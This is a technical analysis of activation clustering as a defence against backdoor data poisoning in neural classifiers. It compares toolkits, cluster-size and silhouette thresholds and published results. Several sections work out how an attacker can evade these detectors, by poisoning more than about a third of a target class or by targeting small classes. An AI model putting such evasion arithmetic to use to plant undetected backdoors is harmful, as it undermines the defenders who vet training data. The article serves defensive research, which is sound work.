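Three open-source packages offer activation clustering, but they don't all use the same method. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documents IBM's version in *art.defences.detector.poison*. TrojanZoo, a collection of backdoor attacks and defences, includes the method in its image package, TrojanVision, and describes it in *training_filtering*. BackdoorBench, a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, covers it in *defense.ac*.

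| Package | Reduction | Clustering | Ways to pick out the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | PCA, FastICA or t-SNE | K-means, number of clusters adjustable | Smaller cluster; distance between clusters; exclusionary reclassification as a further check |
| TrojanVision | FastICA by default, or PCA; 10 dimensions | K-means on the full training set, mini-batch k-means on a sample; 2 clusters by default | Smallest cluster; relative size; silhouette score (default); distance from the class centre |
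| BackdoorBench | PCA | 2 clusters by default | Smaller cluster; relative size; distance; silhouette score |

The choice of reduction probably matters most. FastICA whitens the data, but plain PCA does not. In the earlier example, the class is three times as wide along its widest direction as along the line to the poison, and α = 10%. If the poison lies 6s away, the calculation predicts that k-means will find it after FastICA but miss it after plain PCA. If the class is instead equally wide in both directions and the poison lies 3.5s away, the calculation predicts the opposite. Two research groups reporting results for "activation clustering" may therefore disagree because their software reduces the activations differently.

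The calculation does not apply to t-SNE, the third option in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together, but it distorts the larger distances that k-means uses to choose a split.

TrojanVision uses mini-batch k-means when the defender clusters only a sample of the training set. This method saves time by updating the centres from small random batches instead of all the points at once. But at α = 1%, a batch of 100 examples from the class contains one poisoned example on average, which pulls a centre only slightly towards the poisoned examples.

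The packages also differ in what they do with the clusters. By default, TrojanVision flags a cluster only if it holds less than 35% of the class and the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, meets a threshold of 0.1. The "smaller cluster" rule in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox flags the smaller of a class's two clusters, whatever its size. Of the three packages, only the toolbox documents exclusionary reclassification, the test that Chen and colleagues used in their experiments and judged the best.

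BackdoorBench has two versions of activation clustering. The one in the table removes the flagged examples, retrains the network and measures its accuracy and the attack success rate. The other, *detection_pretrain.ac*, stops after flagging and reports the true and false positive rates. The first version can produce a low attack success rate even when the false positive rate is high, because a filter that discards many clean examples along with the poison still removes the backdoor.

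## What the split does to a class with no poison

The number of clean examples a filter discards depends mostly on the classes with no poison. If an attacker targets one class of CIFAR-10 and poisons 1% of the dataset, the other nine classes still hold at least 44,500 clean images, and k-means splits each of those classes in two as well. The defender therefore has to know how a clean class normally divides to learn anything from a split.

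In *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, Guo, Tondi and Barni explain that activation clustering assumes a clean class forms one homogeneous cluster, which k-means splits into roughly equal halves when forced to find two clusters. This has been proved for some cluster shapes, but real classes follow it only loosely.

### Why the cut goes through the middle

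K-means stops moving its boundary once the boundary lies halfway between the two cluster means. If a bell curve has standard deviation σ and the boundary starts 0.52σ to the right of the centre, 30% of the points lie beyond it. Those points have a mean of 1.16σ, and the other 70% have a mean of −0.50σ. The halfway point is 0.33σ, so the next step moves the boundary there, and further steps bring it closer to the centre.

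Nistor and Popescu (2026), in *A property of log-concave and weakly-symmetric distributions for two step approximations*, prove a more general result for log-concave distributions, a family that includes the bell curve and excludes distributions with more than one peak or very heavy tails. Every log-concave distribution has exactly one best cut. If its mean equals its median, the best cut is at the mean and leaves half the points on each side. For an elliptical cloud in several dimensions, the best cut passes through the mean at right angles to the longest axis.

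The theorem describes a whole distribution, but a defender has only a sample. *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit* (2019) reports that when k-means finds two centres in a sample from a symmetric distribution, they are in practice close to symmetric. For a bell curve, chance typically shifts the split by about one percentage point in a class of 6,000 examples and by nearly four in a class of 500.

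Other cuts are not much worse, though. For a bell curve, the share of the variance that a cut removes depends on its position as follows:

| Share of points in the smaller cluster | Variance removed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64% |
| 40% | 62% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 10% | 34% |

Moving from an even split to 40/60 loses only two percentage points, so a slight irregularity in the class can shift the split that far. A 10/90 split needs a much bigger departure from the bell curve.

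### Lopsided and peaked classes

A class can split unevenly even if it contains no subgroups. In an exponential distribution, the points are densest at one end and thin out steadily towards the other. The best cut puts the 20% in the long tail into one cluster and removes 65% of the variance, slightly more than cutting a bell curve in half does. After whitening, which gives every direction the same variance, k-means would therefore cut along an exponential direction rather than a bell-shaped one. Lopsided directions are plausible because many networks replace negative activations with zero.

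Symmetry doesn't guarantee an even split either. Nistor and Popescu construct a symmetric distribution with just over half of its points in a narrow central band and the rest spread thinly on both sides. It has two equally good cuts, one on each side of the band, and each leaves about 19% of the points in the smaller cluster. A class could take roughly this shape if training gathered most of its examples near the class mean and left the others scattered.

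### Natural subgroups

Suppose a class labelled "truck" is 80% lorries and 20% pickups, and the two form separate groups with means δ apart. Separating them reduces the average squared distance by 0.8 × 0.2 × δ², by the same formula as for poison. With the spreads defined as before, this reduction is larger than the one from halving the class if δ is more than about 2σ without whitening, or 3.3s with it. K-means then returns a cluster of pickups containing 20% of the class, just as it would return a cluster of poison if α were 20%.

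If the class were half lorries and half pickups, the same gap would give a 50/50 split, which looks like a homogeneous class cut in half. Subgroups make the clusters uneven only if the subgroups differ in size or there are more than two of them.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest where such cuts might fall. In the CIFAR-100 group where bicycles and motorcycles stayed apart from the other vehicles, each of the five kinds supplies a fifth of the images, so a cut there would give a 40/60 split. In the group of non-insect invertebrates, crabs and lobsters mixed together while the other three kinds were more distinct, so a cut could conceivably give 40/60 or 20/80.

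When Yang and colleagues trained on merged CIFAR-10 classes, the activations first formed ten clusters, one for each original class, and only later moved together by label. A defender who stops training early may therefore see wider gaps within a clean class. Yang and colleagues also proved, for a small network and artificial data, that two clusters of inputs with the same label can keep clearly separate activations after training.

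### How ten clean classes divided

Chen and colleagues ran their clustering on clean versions of their datasets as well as poisoned ones. The smaller cluster held between 30% and 47% of each class:

| Clean class | Share in the smaller cluster |
|---|---|
| MNIST 0 | 47% |
| LISA warning signs | 45% |
| MNIST 3 | 44% |
| Negative film reviews | 44% |
| MNIST 2 | 43% |
| MNIST 1 | 42% |
| MNIST 5 | 37% |
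| LISA speed limits | 37% |
| MNIST 4 | 30% |
| MNIST 7, 8 and 9 merged | 30% |
| **Average** | **39.9%** |

The activation clustering paper describes clean classes as splitting into clusters of roughly equal size. This is reasonably accurate for six of the ten MNIST classes, but the other four split less evenly. If a class's activations were distributed symmetrically, chance would move the split only about one percentage point from 50/50, so the activations for most of these digits are not symmetric.

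How a class will split is hard to predict from its contents. Warning signs are the most varied class in the table, yet they split almost evenly, while speed-limit signs, which look much alike, split 37/63. The merged class's 30% cluster is close in size to the third of the class that each digit contributes, so k-means may have separated most of one digit from the other two. But plain 4s split just as unevenly, perhaps because people write them with either an open or a closed top. Chen and colleagues don't report what the clean clusters contained.

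They also give only one figure per class, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs. That variation can be large. Tamang clustered clean CIFAR-10 data in five runs and got false alarms in two.

### The cost of calling every smaller cluster poison

If a dataset has no poison and its classes split like these ten, the "smaller cluster" rule in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox would discard about two fifths of the examples. For the digits 0 to 5 alone, it would discard about 14,600 of roughly 36,000 images, all false positives.

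The rule does little better when there is a real attack on a single class. Suppose an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 class and the other nine classes keep their 5,000 images each. If k-means isolates the poisoned images perfectly but the defender also discards 40% of each of the other classes, the defender discards 18,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones, a precision of 2.7%. The main digit experiment of Chen and colleagues could not have exposed this problem, because it had no clean classes.

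Discarding one k-means cluster does more harm than discarding the same number of examples at random, because the cluster's examples all come from one side of the class. If that side consists of the pickups, the network is retrained without any pickups labelled as trucks, and its average accuracy may barely change if pickups are also rare in the test set.

Researchers have measured this kind of harm with other poisoning defences. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) found that recent defences pick out minority examples as well as poison, because they rely on similar signs to find both. In one case, removing the minority examples lowered group robustness, which measures how well a network does on such groups, from 55% to 41%. *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* found that many defences improve security but harm some subpopulations. A defender can limit the damage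 by using the "smaller" rule only to pick clusters for a further check, such as exclusionary reclassification.

### When two is the wrong number of clusters

Guo and colleagues object to the two-cluster model itself, pointing out that clean classes often form several clusters because their members vary. Their method uses DBSCAN, which doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. When they applied it to face images of the 12 people with the most pictures in YouTubeFace, more than 2,600 each, the clean classes split into distinct clusters. This is unsurprising for images taken from videos, since frames from the same video tend to look alike.

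The exact number of clusters may not be reliable, because Guo and colleagues first reduced the activations to two dimensions with UMAP, which can distort larger distances much as t-SNE does. Some gaps may be wider in the reduced data than in the original activations.

Forcing several groups into two clusters can make the sizes close to arbitrary. Suppose a clean class consists of K compact groups of equal size, each the same distance δ from all the others. Putting m of them in one cluster and K − m in the other removes

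(m/K) · ((K − m)/K) · (δ²/2) · (1/m + 1/(K − m)) = δ²/(2K)

per example. The m cancels out, so every way of dividing the groups scores the same. With five groups, a 20/80 split is exactly as good as a 40/60 split, and small accidents of training decide between them. That could explain why Tamang's runs on the same clean data disagreed. Tamang also mentions visual subclasses as a possible cause, but did not test the idea.

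When a class contains several natural groups, the best two-way split can still separate the poison if it lies much further from those groups than they lie from one another. In Guo and colleagues' tests on faces, activation clustering separated poison well, except when the poisoned fraction was very small or above one half. Their conclusion that methods assuming one clean and one poisoned cluster do not work on such classes is therefore too strong.

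If the data determine the number of clusters, a clean class can produce several small clusters, so a small cluster is no longer suspicious in itself. Guo and colleagues address this by testing how each cluster affects the network's predictions. They take the difference between the cluster's mean and the mean of known clean examples of the class, and add it to the activations of clean examples from other classes. If the network then assigns most of those examples to the cluster's class, they call the cluster poisoned. But this test requires a small set of verified clean data, which activation clustering was designed to do without.

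### Every class is another chance of a false alarm

A defender who tests each class separately gets a separate opportunity for error with each one. If a test wrongly flags a clean class with probability f, and errors in different classes are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm among C clean classes is

1 − (1 − f)^C.

| Clean classes (C) | Chance of a false alarm if f = 5% | f needed to keep that chance at 5% |
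|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.51% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.051% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 0.0051% |

The errors may not be independent, since all the classes pass through the same network. Dividing the acceptable overall risk by the number of classes is still safe, because the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed C × f. This division gives almost the same limits as the last column.

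How much false flags matter depends on the defender's goal. If the goal is only to filter the data, the expected loss doesn't grow with the number of classes. A test that flags 5% of clean classes and removes 30% of the examples in each flagged class will remove about 1.5% of a clean dataset, whether it has ten equal classes or a thousand. But if the goal is to find out whether the dataset has been attacked at all, the same test is useless with a hundred classes, because it will almost always flag at least one clean class. Even if one class is poisoned and the test catches it, the test will also flag about five clean ones.

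A stricter test avoids these false alarms but misses more poison. Datasets with many classes also tend to have fewer examples in each, which makes the clean splits noisier. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10.

Ten clean classes are far too few to show that a test is strict enough. If a test raised no false alarms on ten independent clean classes, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below the 0.051% needed for a hundred classes, a defender would need to run the test on about 5,800 clean classes without a false alarm.

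## Relative cluster size

The cheapest way to look for poison in a split class is to count the members of its two clusters. If k-means has isolated a small group of poisoned examples, one cluster should be much smaller than the other. If it has cut a clean class through the middle, they should be about the same size. With n₁ and n₂ members in the clusters, the relative cluster size is

s = min(n₁, n₂) / (n₁ + n₂),

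and the test flags the smaller cluster as poison if s is below a threshold τ.

Chen and colleagues offer relative cluster size as a faster alternative to exclusionary reclassification, which requires training a second network. In their experiments, k-means separated poisoned from clean examples more than 99% of the time, so s nearly equaled α, the poisoned fraction of the class.

### The bound on the attacker

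Chen and colleagues tell the defender to set the threshold τ to the largest share of a class that an attacker could have poisoned, rather than to a fixed value. A defender who bought the data from several suppliers might know that none of them provided more than a tenth of any class, but one who scraped it from the web usually has no such figure. Setting τ slightly above this maximum is safer, because if an attacker poisons that much, a few clean examples grouped with the poisoned ones can raise the cluster's relative size above τ.

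The bound has to apply to each class. Suppose a defender is confident that poison makes up at most 5% of the whole dataset. With ten equal classes, an attacker who puts all the poison in one class can raise α to 33%. With a hundred equal classes, the same amount of poison raises α to 83%, so the smaller cluster is the clean one.

The test works only if k-means isolates the poison, α is below both τ and one half, and the smaller cluster in each clean class holds more than a fraction τ of that class's examples. With a higher τ, the test can catch heavier poisoning but also flags more clean classes.

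### How little room there is

Chen and colleagues measured how ten classes split with and without poison. Seven digit classes and the speed-limit signs, all with 15% poison, split 15/85. The film reviews split 9/91, into clusters of 479 and 4,798. The most heavily poisoned class, the warning signs, split 29/71. The most uneven clean classes were the 4s and the merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s, which both split 30/70.

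A threshold between 29% and 30% would have sorted all twenty splits correctly, but nobody could have known that in advance. The usual threshold is higher, at 35%. TrojanVision uses it by default, and *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a study of attacks on malware classifiers, reports the same value in the code of IBM's toolbox. With τ = 0.35, the test flags all ten poisoned classes, but also both clean classes that split 30/70.

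The table shows several thresholds applied to the same splits. The last column covers the case where the clean classes are equally large and the defender discards every flagged cluster.

| Threshold (τ) | Poisoned classes flagged | Clean classes flagged | Clean data discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.35 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6.0% |
| 0.40 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 13.4% |
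| 0.46 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 35.2% |

A threshold of 0.25 seems to suit most of the poisoned classes, which had only 15% poison. But Chen and colleagues also clustered digits with 33% poison and separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones almost perfectly. That poisoned cluster is larger than the 30% cluster in the clean 4s, so any threshold high enough to flag it would also flag the clean 4s.

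Some clean classes split far more unevenly. *Jigsaw Puzzle* includes three networks trained on unpoisoned Android apps to classify them as malware or benign. The malware class split 4/96 in all three networks, while the benign class split 43/57, 31/69 and 32/68. A threshold of 0.35 therefore flags five of the six clean classes. To avoid flagging the malware classes, the threshold would have to be below 0.04, which would miss nearly all the poison that k-means can find. The malware classes may split this way because malware comes in families of closely related apps. By the earlier calculation for whitened data, k-means would split off a family making up 4% of the class if it lay about seven times its own spread away from the rest.

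### A test at four poisoning rates

In September 2026, Tamang published a test of the size rule on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the chest X-rays of PneumoniaMNIST. Tamang trained 40 networks, using five random seeds for each combination of dataset and poisoning rate (0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set). The trigger was a 3×3-pixel white square near the bottom right corner, and every poisoned image was labeled as a single target class.

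The networks were small ResNets trained for ten epochs. Tamang took the activations from the last of the three blocks, before the network averages them over the image, so each CIFAR-10 image gave roughly 8,000 numbers. PCA without whitening reduced these to ten dimensions. The rule flagged the smaller cluster in a class if it held at most 35% of that class's examples.

| Dataset | Share of dataset poisoned (p) | Poisoned fraction of the class (α) | Attack success rate | Poison flagged |
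|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16.2% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33.3% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50.0% | 97.2% | 0.0% |

On the X-rays, the rule worked almost perfectly. At the 10% rate, it flagged between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images in each of five runs, with no false positives. This held even for a network whose accuracy on clean test images was 46.8%, lower than it would have scored by labeling every image "pneumonia". The result at the 1% rate is also impressive, because with only 47 poisoned images in a class of 1,261, k-means could easily have split the class roughly in half instead.

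On CIFAR-10, the rule caught 96% of the poisoned examples at a 5% poisoning rate but none at 10%, although the backdoor worked slightly better at the higher rate. A defender relying on the rule would have had no warning that the network trained at the 10% rate put 97% of triggered images in the attacker's chosen class.

### Escaping the test by adding more poison

The collapse fits the arithmetic of α. On CIFAR-10, poison amounting to 10% of the dataset makes up half of the target class. If k-means isolates the poison exactly, the smaller cluster reaches the threshold when p / (q + p) = τ, where q is the target class's original share of the dataset. Solving for p gives

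p = τq / (1 − τ).

With q = 0.10 and τ = 0.35, this is 0.035 / 0.65, or about 5.4%. Tamang's 5% setting used 2,500 poisoned images, fewer than 200 below the number at which the test stops working.

In terms of the class alone, the attacker escapes by adding more than about 54 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. If the dataset has many classes, that is a tiny part of the whole:

| Dataset | Clean examples in the target class | Poisoned examples needed to escape | Share of the dataset |
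|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1,214 | 654 | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 2,693 | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 270 | 0.54% |

This is a problem for the defender, since one would expect more poison to make an attack easier to detect. The added images can still expose the attack through the size of the class. Anyone who knows that the CIFAR-10 classes should be equal will notice one with 7,693 images when the other nine have about 4,700 each. In data collected from the web, classes differ in size anyway, and the attacker can add the poison to a small one.

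### What the unflagged clusters contained

Tamang confirmed only part of this explanation. The saved output shows that half of the target class was poisoned and that the rule flagged none of the 50,000 training images in any of the five runs. The smaller cluster therefore held more than 35% of every class. But Tamang did not inspect the clusters, so it is unknown whether k-means separated the poisoned images from the clean ones.

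The other detector in the study, the spectral method of Tran and colleagues, failed at the same setting. Its AUC fell to 0.545, close to guessing, and Tamang offers no explanation. The spectral method would fail here even if the clean and poisoned groups were far apart, so the low AUC is not evidence that they overlap. The method scores each image by its squared distance from the class mean along the direction in which the class varies most. At α = 50%, the means of the two groups lie equally far from the class mean, so both groups get similar scores however wide the gap between them.

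Even separating the poisoned images cleanly from the rest would not have helped much at this poisoning rate. With two clusters of 5,000 images, raising τ to 0.5 would make the test flag whichever cluster happened to be slightly smaller.

### False alarms on clean CIFAR-10

On unpoisoned data, the rule flagged no X-rays, but in two of the five CIFAR-10 runs it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images, or 3.5% and 3.0%. Tamang doesn't break these down by class. If the flagged images in each run all came from one class, the flagged clusters held 34.6% and 30.0% of that class, and the larger cluster was 19 images below the limit.

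On that assumption, a threshold of 0.29 would have prevented both false alarms but missed the attack at the 5% rate, where the poison made up 33.3% of the class. The same trade-off arises with Chen and colleagues' digits at 33% poison, so it is not limited to one dataset or one way of reducing the activations.

Two false alarms among fifty clean classes is a rate of 4% per class. At that rate, a clean dataset with ten classes would produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time, so false alarms in two of five runs are unsurprising. The lack of false alarms on the X-rays is weaker evidence than it looks, because five runs with two classes each make only ten tests.

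### Combining size with a second detector

Tamang mainly aimed to combine the two detectors. An image's combined score is the average of its spectral rank within its class and its clustering flag, which is 0 or 1. On the poisoned X-rays, this gave an AUC of at least 0.996, compared with 0.894 to 0.986 for the spectral method alone. On CIFAR-10, the combined AUC was 0.968 at the 1% rate, 0.963 at 5% and 0.545 at 10%. Clustering flagged no images at the 10% rate, so the combined ranking was the same as the spectral ranking.

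The study also includes a stricter rule, which counts an image as poison only if the clustering flags it and its spectral score is in the top tenth of its class. In one X-ray run with 235 poisoned images, the size rule alone caught all of them with no false positives. The stricter rule caught 145, the most it could, because the class held 1,449 images and only the top tenth were eligible. Requiring the two detectors to agree reintroduced a fixed limit on how much poison the test can find.

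### Results across the range of α

*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* covers a wider range of poisoning. Guo, Tondi and Barni trained MNIST networks at 16 values of α, up to 55%, with each digit in turn as the target class. Their dirty-label attacks used two triggers, a 3×3-pixel pattern and a "ramp" that gradually brightens the image from one side to the other. They counted only attacks that worked on more than 90% of triggered images and reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

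The chosen τ is the threshold that brought the average false positive rate on a small set of clean images closest to 5%. The AUC doesn't depend on this choice because it covers all thresholds.

| α | Pixel pattern: poison caught | Pixel pattern: AUC | Ramp: poison caught | Ramp: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 9.9% | 0.628 | 9.0% | 0.593 |
| 9.6% | 39.5% | 0.757 | 40.0% | 0.786 |
| 13.4% | 79.2% | 0.958 | 79.8% | 0.962 |
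| 18.6% | 99.4% | 0.997 | 99.2% | 0.995 |
| 25.8% | 99.3% | 0.997 | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| 35.9% | 0% | 0.998 | 0% | 0.999 |
| 55.0% | 0% | 0.001 | 0% | 0.002 |

The test works well when α, the share of poison, is roughly 20% to 30%. The results are almost the same for two triggers that look nothing alike, so the share of poison seems to matter much more than the trigger.

Below 10%, the test misses most of the poison. The averages for the pixel pattern, 9.9%, 39.5% and 79.2%, are close to 10%, 40% and 80%, so k-means may have isolated the poison completely for one, four and eight of the ten target digits, respectively, and not at all for the others. This could happen if each digit has its own value of α below which halving the class gives k-means a lower error than separating the poison. Changing τ can't help with the digits where k-means fails, because their poison is spread over both clusters.

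These results are much worse than those of Chen and colleagues, who separated the poison in all ten digits at α = 10%. The two studies used different networks and different poison. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the poison in each class came from one other digit, while Guo and colleagues took it from all nine, which probably scattered it more widely. Source variety can't fully explain the gap, though, because Tamang also drew poison from all the other CIFAR-10 classes and still caught 91.6% of it at α = 9.1%.

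At 35.9%, the test detects none of the poison, even though the AUC is nearly perfect. K-means had isolated the poison, and only the size limit kept the test from flagging it. Tamang suspected this was happening on CIFAR-10 but didn't check.

At 55% the AUC is almost zero because k-means still separates the clean and poisoned digits, but the clean ones now form the smaller cluster. With Guo and colleagues' threshold, the test flags nothing. The "smaller" rule in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has no size limit, so it would discard the clean digits and leave a target class made up almost entirely of poisoned ones.

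Other data follow this pattern less closely. For 16 classes of German traffic signs, with a faint wave pattern as the trigger, the AUC was 0.793 at α = 5%, between 0.917 and 0.958 for α from 13.4% to 45%, and 0.869 at 55%. If k-means had separated poisoned from clean signs at 55%, the AUC should have dropped to nearly zero, as it did for digits. In most of the runs at 55%, the smaller cluster must have been mainly poison, perhaps because k-means split the poison into two groups.

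Guo and colleagues tested activation clustering on CIFAR-10 with α between 9.6% and 45%. Its AUC fell to 0.77 at the low end of this range for an ordinary pixel trigger. For a trigger that worked only on one source class, the AUC was about 0.75 when α was 13.4% or less, but the attack was easy to detect when α was 18.6% or more. A third attack bent the images slightly instead of adding a pattern, and the method detected it well only when α was large.

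### Why clean data cannot set the threshold

Guo and colleagues found no value of τ that worked for every α. One reason is that the test flags whole clusters. A clean class adds no false positives while its smaller cluster's share of the class stays above τ, but it loses that entire cluster once the share falls below τ. The false positive rate therefore changes in jumps. For the ten clean classes of Chen and colleagues, it jumps from 0% to 6% as τ passes 30%, so a defender can't get a rate of 5%.

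A threshold chosen this way ends up near the size of the smallest clean clusters. In Guo and colleagues' digit experiments, it must usually have been between 25.8% and 35.9%, because the test caught nearly everything at 25.8% and nothing at 35.9%. The false positive rate on the poisoned datasets was often zero instead of the intended 5%, but that is of little value when the test also misses the poison.

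The right threshold depends on where false alarms begin and how much poison the attacker has used, but a defender can learn only the first from clean data. Catching poison at α = 45% would take a τ of about 0.46, which for Chen and colleagues' classes means discarding 35% of the clean data. For poison below 10%, the defender would lose the same amount of clean data and often still not get two clusters that separate the poison.

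Guo and colleagues set thresholds in the same way for three other detectors, including their own, and got false positive rates close to 5% on both clean and poisoned datasets. None of the three uses cluster size alone to decide whether a class is poisoned. Guo and colleagues' method detected an average of 98.3% of the poisoned examples with the pixel pattern and 97.5% with the ramp, but all three detectors need examples that the defender knows are clean.

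## Silhouette score

The silhouette score, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1987, measures how far apart the two clusters lie. The size rule does not measure this separation, so it gives the same result for clusters of 15% and 85% whether they touch or have a wide gap between them.

### Scoring a single point

Take one example from a class that k-means has split in two. Let a be its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its mean distance to the members of the other cluster. The example's silhouette score is

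S = (b − a) / max(a, b).

An example's score is close to 1 if it lies much nearer to its own cluster than to the other, about 0 if it is equally far from both, and negative if it is nearer to the other cluster. The score of the class is the average over its examples.

Suppose five points lie on a line, with 1, 2 and 3 in one cluster and 8 and 10 in the other:

| Point | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
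| 1 | 1.5 | 8 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.75 |

The average is 0.77, as expected for two clearly separate groups. But the six evenly spaced points from 1 to 6, which have no gap to divide them, still average 0.51 when split in the middle. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a class with no separate groups would get.

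### From a score to a verdict

Chen and colleagues noticed in plots of the film reviews that the poisoned class formed two clusters and the clean class only one. They therefore treat a high silhouette score, which indicates that two clusters fit the class well, as a sign of poisoning. They label the smaller cluster as poison because they assume the attacker has poisoned less than half of the class. If the score is low, they consider the class clean. Ideally, the defender uses trusted data to measure the scores of clean classes. Without such data, Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

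The silhouette score can't directly compare a two-cluster split with a single cluster, because b is undefined when there is only one cluster. Chen and colleagues also tried the gap statistic, which can. It compares how tightly the points gather around their cluster centres with the same measure for random data that have no clusters. The researchers call the attempt "largely unsuccessful" and give no figures.

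### Ten classes with and without poison

They report silhouette scores for the same twenty splits whose sizes appeared in the previous sections:

| Class | With poison | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| MNIST 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| MNIST 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| MNIST 3 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| MNIST 4 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| MNIST 5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| MNIST 7, 8 and 9 merged | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| LISA speed limits | 0.13 | 0.11 |
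| LISA warning signs | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative film reviews | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| **Average** | **0.19** | **0.09** |

Nine of the ten classes scored higher with poison than without, although Chen and colleagues describe poisoned classes as scoring "consistently higher." The exception was the warning signs, which scored 0.09 with and without poison, even though k-means had perfectly separated the poisoned examples in that class.

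If the test flags every class that reaches the threshold, it makes these errors:

| Threshold | Poisoned classes missed | Clean classes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 0 |

The number of missed poisoned classes could be one higher at both 0.10 and 0.15, because the published scores are rounded and one poisoned class has a published score equal to each threshold. A threshold of 0.12 looks best, but choosing it requires already knowing which classes are poisoned.

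On the same data, ranking the splits by cluster size gives an AUC of 1, slightly better than the 0.93 from ranking them by silhouette score.

On these splits, TrojanVision's default combination of the two tests would make two errors, failing to flag the warning signs and wrongly flagging the merged digit class. A silhouette threshold of 0.10 alone makes four errors, and the 35% size limit alone makes two, both false alarms.

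### Why the scores are so low

By a common rule of thumb, an average silhouette score above 0.5 indicates reasonable clustering, and a score between 0.25 and 0.5 indicates weak clustering. Only two of the ten poisoned classes reach 0.25, although k-means separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones almost perfectly. The scores are low because Chen and colleagues measured distances in ten whitened dimensions, while the two clusters differ mainly along one. The other nine dimensions add the same scatter to distances within a cluster as to distances between clusters, which brings the score closer to 0.

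A rough calculation shows how strong this effect is. It uses root-mean-square distances in place of mean distances and assumes that both clusters are equally scattered. The mean squared distance between two random points in a cloud is twice the cloud's total variance. Whitening gives each of the ten directions a variance of 1, and halving a bell-shaped class removes 0.64 of the variance along one of them. Each half then has a total variance of 9.36, so

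a ≈ √(2 × 9.36) = 4.33.

The means of the two halves lie 1.6 apart, which adds about 2.55 to the squared distance between points in different halves:

b ≈ √(18.73 + 2.55) = 4.61.

A clean class should therefore score about 1 − 4.33/4.61, or 0.06.

Now suppose that k-means isolates the poison and that the gap is very wide compared with the scatter along it. The gap then accounts for all the variance in its direction, which leaves 9 within the clusters. Since whitening has scaled α(1 − α)Δ² to 1, the squared distance between the means is 1 / (α(1 − α)), and

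S ≈ 1 − √(18 / (18 + 1 / (α(1 − α)))).

Once the poisoned examples are well separated from the clean ones, moving them further away doesn't raise the silhouette score, because whitening shrinks the gap back to the same size.

| Classes | α | Calculated score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten without poison | 0% | 0.06 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Film reviews | 9% | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Seven digit classes and speed limits | 15% | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.33, average 0.19 |
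| Warning signs | 29% | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The calculation puts the averages in the right order, and its values are close for such a crude method. It also explains the tie for the warning signs, since a heavily poisoned class can score at most about 0.11 and clean classes score that high too.

Natural subgroups may explain why all the clean classes scored above 0.06. The formula for isolated poison also applies to two harmless groups, so a class that falls into separate groups of 30% and 70% should score 0.11. The clean merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s split 30/70 and scored 0.11.

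### Compact poison scores lower

The eight classes with 15% poison all split 15/85, yet their scores range from 0.10 to 0.33. Differences in variance between the poisoned and clean examples could produce much of that range. The calculated score rises from 0.17 to 0.25 if the poisoned examples have twice the variance of the clean ones in the other nine directions, and falls to 0.11 if they have half.

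Compact poison lowers the silhouette score, even though it might seem easier to detect, because the score is an average over the whole class and 85% of the class is clean. A clean example is nearer, on average, to a compact cluster than to a scattered one with the same centre, so its b is smaller. Whitening also fixes the variance of the whole class, so if the poison is compact, the clean examples must be more spread out, which makes their a larger. The poisoned examples score very well, but there are too few of them to offset the lower scores of the clean ones.

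The poisoned class of 2s may be an example of this. It scored only 0.10, although k-means separated its poisoned examples from the clean ones with 99.95% accuracy in the main experiment. A low silhouette score is therefore poor evidence that the two clusters are mixed.

### More poison lowers the score

Between 9% and 29% poison, the calculated score halves. It keeps falling until α reaches 50%, where it is 0.10. Each threshold therefore has a value of α above which even perfectly isolated poison should pass as clean:

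| Threshold | Isolated poison escapes if α is above |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 39% |
| 0.12 | 26% |
| 0.15 | 18% |

The size rule has the same weakness, but exploiting it usually takes more poison. Adding about 1,100 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 would be enough to exploit a silhouette threshold of 0.15, while exploiting the 35% size limit would take almost 2,700.

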